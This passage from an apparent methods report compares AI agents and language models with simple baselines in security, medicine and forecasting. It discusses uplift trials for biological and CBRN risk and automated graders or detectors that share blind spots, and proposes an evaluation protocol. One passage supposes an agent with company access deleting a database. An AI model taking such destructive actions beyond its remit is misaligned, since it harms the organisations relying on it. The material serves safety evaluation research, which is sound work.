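| Dixit and colleagues: severity | Phi-3.5, fine-tuned, 2024 | Regression on word counts | 36,325 flaws | Significantly better |
| Empirical Security: exploitation | Gemini 2.5, 2025 | EPSS | 50,000 flaws | Worse |
| Shi and colleagues: affected products | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Always "not affected" | 75 projects | Significantly better |
| Xiong and Zhang: C and C++ alerts | Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Always "real" | 50 alerts | Significantly better |
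| Xiong and Zhang: Java alerts | Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Always "false alarm" | 49 alerts | Not distinguishable |
| Al Haddad and colleagues: urgency | Four models, 2024–25 | None | 384 flaws | Not tested |
| *Medicine* | | | | |
| Wang and colleagues: seven outcomes | 15 models, 2024–25 | Regression and trees | 600 patients | Worse |
| Malhotra and colleagues: shock index | GatorTron, 2022 | Always "normal" | 442 patients | Not distinguishable |
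| Homelessness among veterans | Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | Regression | Top 1% by risk | Not distinguishable |
| Hu and colleagues: admission | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Boosted trees | About 240 admissions | Significantly better |
| Hu and colleagues: vital signs, return visits | Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Boosted trees | 36 and 49 events | Not distinguishable |
| Zambrano Chaves and colleagues: order of survival | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Survival forests | Ten patient groups | Worse |
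| Anderson and colleagues: death within a year | GPT-4o mini, 2024, with regression | Regression without the notes | About 4,200 patients | Significantly better |
| Cui and colleagues: order of survival | HCC-STAR, 2026 | Cancer stage | 4,190 patients | Significantly better |
| Cui and colleagues: treatment | HCC-STAR, 2026 | None | 60 patients | Not tested |
| *ClinicRealm*: death, from notes | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | None | 200 patients | Not tested |
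| *Forecasting* | | | | |
| Fezzi: completion of cancer trials | Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | Boosted trees | 136 trials | Not distinguishable |
| Li and colleagues: Polymarket | Claude models, 2025–26 | Base rate | About 1,500 questions | Significantly better |
| Murphy: dataset questions | BLF, 2026 | Base rates | 200 questions | Significantly better |
| Murphy: market questions | BLF, 2026 | Market price | 200 questions | Not distinguishable |
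| Dominus: ForecastBench | Cassi, 2026 | Market price | At least 50 questions | Not distinguishable |
| Alur and colleagues: mixed markets | Bridgewater agent, 2025 | Market price | 76 questions | Not distinguishable |
| Alur and colleagues: busy markets | Bridgewater agent, 2025 | Market price | 322 markets | Worse, narrowly |
| Tao, Li and Fan: saved searches | GPT-6.1 Sol, 2026 | Market price | 144 questions | Worse, narrowly |
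| Wang, Wang and Deng: open questions | Eight models, 2026 | Market price | 54 questions | Not distinguishable |
| Douven: Manifold, without search | 15 models, 2025 or earlier | Market price | 208 questions | Worse |
| Metaculus, spring tournament | Team of bots, 2026 | None | 99 questions | Not tested |

(Four comparisons are missing because they don't allow a clean verdict. MedAgentBoard's boosted trees saw only each patient's latest visit, Bigan and Dufour's conventional methods had as few as ten patients to learn from, Nel's scoring probably misread some answers, and POLAR's exploitation forecasts earned marks for matching EPSS.)

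Of the 23 comparisons with a simple baseline, the language model or agent was significantly better in 8, not distinguishable in 9 and worse in 6. The result depended heavily on the baseline. In the eight comparisons where the baseline was EPSS or a market price, no system was significantly better and four were worse. Five of the eight wins were against a constant answer, a base rate or cancer stage alone. Two more were against statistical models that didn't use the written notes or reports. Only Dixit and colleagues' model beat a statistical model that used the same text.

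A system that beats a baseline that always gives the same answer can still be useful to a security team, as with GPT-5.5 in VEX-BENCH. Systems with 2026 models did worse than the baseline in 2 of 12 rows, and systems with older models did worse in 4 of 11, but the tasks and baselines differ too much for this to show progress.

These cases came from a search, not a random sample, so 8 out of 23 isn't a survival rate for published claims in general. Some rows come from the same study and use the same test data. Several of the papers were written to test language models rather than to promote a new agent, so losses are probably more common here than in the literature as a whole.

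A representative audit would start with a defined population, such as every paper that claims an agent predicts well and appeared in a chosen set of journals and conferences in one year. The auditors would draw papers from it at random and settle on the baselines before looking at any agent's score. They would then run the baselines on the same cases as the agent and compare the errors case by case, which requires the agent's individual predictions. Papers that don't share enough data should be reported as a separate category, because dropping them would skew the sample toward careful teams. A sample of about 100 testable papers would estimate the survival rate to within 10 percentage points, compared with 16 points for a sample of 36. Getting the data would probably be most of the work, since a language model can now write a decent baseline in one attempt.

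Even that audit would miss unpublished comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's design and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. Leaderboards that keep every entry, as ForecastBench does, can serve a similar purpose if teams can't withdraw an entry after seeing its score.

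## What safety-relevant evaluations should require

A safety-relevant evaluation is a test whose result helps someone decide whether to rely on an AI system, release it or restrict it. The same score can inform different decisions, and each decision needs a different baseline. For example, if a system answers 80% of a set of biology questions correctly, a hospital might take that as a reason to use it, a regulator as a reason to demand safeguards, and a research team as a reason to let it grade other systems.

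| Claim | Compare with | If the two tie |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is good enough to rely on | The best cheap method that the same user could have | Choose the cheaper method |
| The model makes people more dangerous | People who have only existing tools | The question stays open, unless the test was large enough to rule out a serious increase |
| The automated grader or detector is accurate | A cheap classifier, with both checked against human judgements | Both may be good, or both may be wrong in the same way |

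### Relying on an agent

A company considering an agent for vulnerability triage should compare it with the best simple method its own security team could use instead, on the same flaws and with the same number of patches. Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, which used only the scores available on the decision date, is a good model. At a 5% budget, EPSS caught 16 of the 40 later KEV entries from 2025, and CVSS caught 5.

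If the agent caught 12, its developer could truthfully report that it found more than twice as many as the standard severity score, and this weak baseline would make the agent look reliable. But a company that switched to it from EPSS would catch four fewer of the flaws that attackers are known to use, and would leave them unpatched.

The best cheap method depends on the user. A bank that already buys data on attacks should include that data in its baseline, while a small charity may have no better method than installing the updates its suppliers mark as critical. An agent that performs worse than the bank's baseline could still be a large improvement for the charity.

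An agent that caught 20 of the 40 flaws would beat the EPSS baseline but still miss half. The company therefore also needs an absolute standard, such as the number of missed flaws its other defences can handle.

An agent can also fail in ways that a formula can't, for example by answering differently from one run to the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that this happens often. Accuracy rose steadily from the models of early 2024 to those of late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

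If an agent always misses flaws in the same type of software, a team can check that software by hand. But if it misses a different tenth of the flaws on every run, the team doesn't know where to look. An agent with access to the company's systems could also delete a database, whereas a regression can at worst give a wrong number. Comparing accuracy doesn't measure this risk, so the evaluator has to test for it separately.

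### Deciding whether a model is dangerous

An evaluation of whether a model could help someone make a weapon should measure how much more people can do with the model than with the tools they already have, a difference that researchers call uplift. Comparing the model with a regression does not measure this.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked all known AI tools for the other half, the control group,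 including the AI summaries in search engines. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial does not show that the models were harmless. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with a large drop and with more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At the control group's success rate, an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate would require roughly 250 people per group, more than three times as many as took part.

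The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models grew the cells successfully more often (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059), and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate is that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models will improve and people will get better at using them.

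The burden of proof should therefore differ between the two kinds of claim. After an inconclusive result, a company testing a triage agent can sensibly keep its old method, but a developer testing for uplift shouldn't remove its safeguards. The developer should state in advance the largest uplift it would accept, and remove the safeguards only if the whole interval lies below that limit. If the limit were a doubling, this trial would not justify removing them, even though the difference between the groups was far from significant.

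Leaving out the control group causes the opposite error. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with limited scientific training planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used only public tools such as a search engine, some used a language model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the model's instructions reached expert level in all four areas, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological attacks. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the instructions would have reported an increased risk in all four areas.

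Uplift also varies with the task. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Equal performance in the laboratory can't rule out uplift on computer-based tasks, and that uplift could matter to someone who can already do the laboratory work.

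Evaluators should think as carefully about the control group's tools as about the model. Existing tools now include search engines that write AI summaries and models that other companies have already released. A control group with all of these lets evaluators measure what one more release would add, which is what a developer usually wants to know. But if five successive models each raise people's success rate by 20% over the one before, together they raise it by a factor of $1.2^5$, or about 2.5, even though no single release looks alarming. Evaluators should therefore keep a second control group without any AI to measure the total increase.

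### Trusting an automated grader

Language models now grade many of the tests on which safety decisions depend. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. A simple classifier should be checked against the same judgements, to show whether the language model is enough of an improvement to justify its higher cost.

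*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports such a comparison, run in September 2026. Three low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek made 5,003 judgements, such as whether a chatbot's reply met a particular criterion. Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, made the same judgements. In October, Rao and Callison-Burch added a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider. The answers being judged came from nine sets that people had already graded.

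Each decision model was compared with three language models on nine sets, for a total of 27 comparisons. Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four, with no significant difference in the other 19. The Decider was more accurate in eight and less accurate in five. The language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much, depending on the model and the settings. Jev's main run over all nine sets cost about six cents.

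Two graders can tie on these tests and both be poor. On essays by English learners, Jev gave the same grade as the human raters 13% of the time, and the three language models did so 14%, 15% and 30% of the time. A typical human rater matched the average of the other raters 51% of the time. The Decider came close to that rate, so better automated grading was possible.

Neither decision model is clearly a simple baseline, because the Decider is a fine-tuned language model with 27 billion parameters and Jev's developer has not disclosed its training data. But Rao and Callison-Burch included two baselines that never read the answer they are grading. On a set of ratings of AI assistants' replies, a baseline that gave every reply the same ratings was right 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models, which scored between 39% and 55%. One version of the Decider did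 better, at 63.1%, but its training data included ratings from the same collection. On another set, a baseline that knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was right 68.1% of the time. No grader did significantly better, so one that scores 70% on this set may have learned little more than to recognise ChatGPT's style.

The graders also made the same mistakes. In a sample of the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Agreement between two automated graders is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and a second model would catch few of the first one's most confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test detectors of dangerous behaviour, but an evaluator who plans to use two such detectors together should check whether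 they miss the same cases. A list of keywords or a regression on word counts would be a natural simple baseline for a detector.

### When the simple baseline scores zero

Simple baselines are most useful for predictions and judgements with a limited number of possible answers. They are of little use when succeeding by chance is practically impossible and success is easy to verify. For example, a regression or a constant answer would score zero at breaking into a hardened test network or writing a proof that a proof-checking program accepts, so comparing an agent with these baselines adds no information beyond whether the agent succeeded.

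The evaluator should confirm that a do-nothing agent fails the test, so that passing by default is ruled out, and check whether the solution is in the agent's training data. Running existing attack tools against the same network shows how much of the danger is new. If those tools also get in, the agent adds less to what attackers could already do, but it still broke in and the network is still unsafe.

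Repeated attempts also need different treatment here. Someone who relies on an agent can't pick out its best run in advance, but an attacker can simply keep trying and will notice when an attempt works. If an agent breaks in on 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

An agent that succeeds in only 2% of its attempts to break into networks could be a serious threat if attempts are cheap, even though that success rate would make it useless to most employers. The evaluator should report the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts and the cost of each attempt.

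### A protocol

For claims about predictions and judgements, an evaluator can take eight steps in order. The triage agent serves as the example.

1. Fix the decision and the date. The decision might be which 5% of newly published flaws to patch 30 days after publication, with success defined as a KEV listing in the following 180 days. Anyone can verify a listing date, even though attacks may have begun earlier. Martinuz and Ceravolo note that evaluators have given inconsistent CVSS ratings, so the record should show who supplied each score. Both sides should follow Alpay and Alpay's rule of using only evidence that was visible at the decision time.

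2. Register the baselines before anyone sees the agent's results. The list should include a constant answer, the score that the team already uses and a model fitted to past cases, together with the main measure and the margin that would justify switching. The biology trial shows why the measure has to be on the list. Among participants who attended nearly every session, those with language models were significantly better at growing cells (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025). Researchers who were free to pick their main result afterwards could have led with that figure. Hong and colleagues had already registered completion of the whole sequence.

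3. Give both sides the same information and the same tuning budget. If the developers revise the agent's prompt 20 times, the regression should get 20 attempts at its settings. The International Network advises evaluators to record every such change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An agent that can search will usually have more information than a formula, so it is worth running the comparison twice, once with the formula's inputs only and once with everything each side would have in real use. The restricted run shows which method weighs the evidence better, and the unrestricted run shows which one the company should choose.

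4. Recalibrate both sides on the same earlier cases, and freeze the corrections before the test period begins.

5. Report skill with intervals and cost. The interval should be for the difference between the agent and the strongest baseline, and the cost should include the time staff spend checking answers. Running the agent several times on each case shows how much its results vary by chance. (The Princeton University researchers use five runs.) In AI 800-3, a report from 2026, NIST proposes a type of regression that can separate differences between models from differences between questions. It illustrates the method with 22 language models on three benchmarks, and finds that in many cases it gives more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques.

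6. Test incremental value. With a budget of 100 patches, the evaluator can compare the top 100 flaws according to EPSS with the 100 chosen by a regression that uses both EPSS and the agent's forecast. If the second list catches more exploited flaws on new data, the agent is worth considering even if it loses to EPSS on its own.

7. Publish case-level outputs, with one row for each flaw that gives the decision date, every method's forecast and the outcome. Outsiders can then add a baseline that the evaluator left out. Some details of dangerous-capability tests could help attackers. For those, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, suggest giving the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including that body's statement in the public report.

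8. Refresh the baseline. EPSS changed in June 2026, so a win over the previous version is weak evidence about an agent that a company might buy now. The evaluator should repeat the test whenever either side changes, and from time to time even if neither does, because attackers change too.

An uplift trial can follow much the same order, but the baseline is a group of people using existing tools instead of a formula. Recalibration doesn't apply there, and incremental value is the main result.

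### What existing guidance covers

Published guidance covers parts of this sequence. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists the same 27 items for any report on a medical prediction model, whether the model is a regression or a neural network. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) is a companion guideline for medical studies of language models. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, and the International Network's document builds on it. STREAM is a checklist for the chemical and biological tests in AI developers' own reports. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

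| Guidance | What it calls for | Related protocol steps |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Test data kept apart from training and tuning data; discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness | Fair tuning, skill |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Performance on the specific task; human oversight | Fixing the decision, skill |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Clear objectives, documented settings, uncertainty, item-level results, qualified claims | Fixing the decision, fair tuning, intervals, case-level outputs |
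| International Network | Clear objectives, human or AI baselines where they suit the purpose, a record of tuning, validated graders | Fixing the decision, baselines, fair tuning |
| STREAM | Results that would rule a danger in or out, a comparison point, uncertainty, whether the developer registered its criteria in advance | Fixing the decision, registration, intervals |
| EU code | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Fair comparison, case-level outputs |

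STREAM is the most specific about baselines. A developer should describe its human baseline, or explain why one isn't suitable and give another point of comparison. A simple statistical baseline could fill that role, though the checklist doesn't mention one. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation, so a test with a weak baseline could pass if the developer describes it clearly. Clear reporting also seems to be rare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist, which didn't exist when the developers wrote them, and Gupta and colleagues state that no single model report has satisfied the criteria.

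The emphasis on human baselines is a weakness when the claim is about relying on an agent, because a simple formula might also beat the humans. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* reviews 115 human baselines and concludes that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure performance differences robustly. A formula is much easier to document, and anyone with the data can rerun it.

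The International Network's document excludes tests of agents and uplift studies from its scope and refers readers to other guidance. The EU code's requirements are broad enough to cover both. An uplift claim without a control group arguably lacks internal validity, because nobody can separate the model's contribution from what people could have found on the internet. A triage test on an unrealistic mix of flaws may lack external validity, meaning its results may not hold in real use. These are interpretations, so a regulator that wanted simple baselines would do better to require them explicitly.

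### Are baselines worth the trouble?

The effort of building baselines is no longer a good reason to leave them out when the data are tables with known outcomes. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, raising the time limit for Claude Opus 5's scripts from 30 to 150 minutes did not improve the average result on nine tasks. Other data can be harder. On six of the 36 tasks, the baseline closed less than half of the gap to the published method, and all six used raw sequences, molecular structures or atomic coordinates. The amount of data mattered more than computing time. With a tenth of the training cases, the median share of the gap closed fell from 82% to 62%, although this was measured on only nine tasks and the drop could be chance.

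The objection is much stronger for claims of danger. The biology trial used a fully equipped laboratory and 153 paid participants over two months and was still too small. No developer can repeat that for every release. Gupta and colleagues distinguish preliminary screening from a confirmed finding of risk, which suggests a cheaper approach in which the developer first tests the model alone and runs a controlled trial only if the model performs near expert level. The safeguards stay in place in the meantime, so the developer bears the burden of the delay.

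Another objection is that people can choose baselines to favour either side. A developer can pick a weak baseline, and a critic can try many and report whichever beats the agent, which is harder to spot. Suppose ten baselines are all as good as the agent, and each one's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest-scoring baseline will look about three points better than it is, on average. Registration limits both tricks. The developer and a critic can each nominate baselines, and the evaluator can choose the strongest on earlier cases and then score only that one against the agent on new cases.

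The last objection is that a comparison on one task ignores an agent's breadth and its explanations. Breadth is valuable because one agent might rank flaws, draft the patches and answer a manager's questions, while a company that relied on formulas would need a separate one for each prediction and would still need someone to draft the patches. The company should count the cost of maintaining those formulas. But an agent that drafts patches well may still rank flaws badly, so the company can take the ranking from EPSS and let the agent do the rest.

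An agent's explanation can help an analyst notice a mistake or persuade the analyst to accept one. To test which effect is larger, an evaluator can randomly assign analysts to see the baseline's score, the agent's answer alone, or the agent's answer with its explanation, and then compare their decisions. Asking users whether the agent helped is a poor substitute for this trial. In the biology trial, people with language models thought the models were less useful by week 8 than they had in week 2, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.
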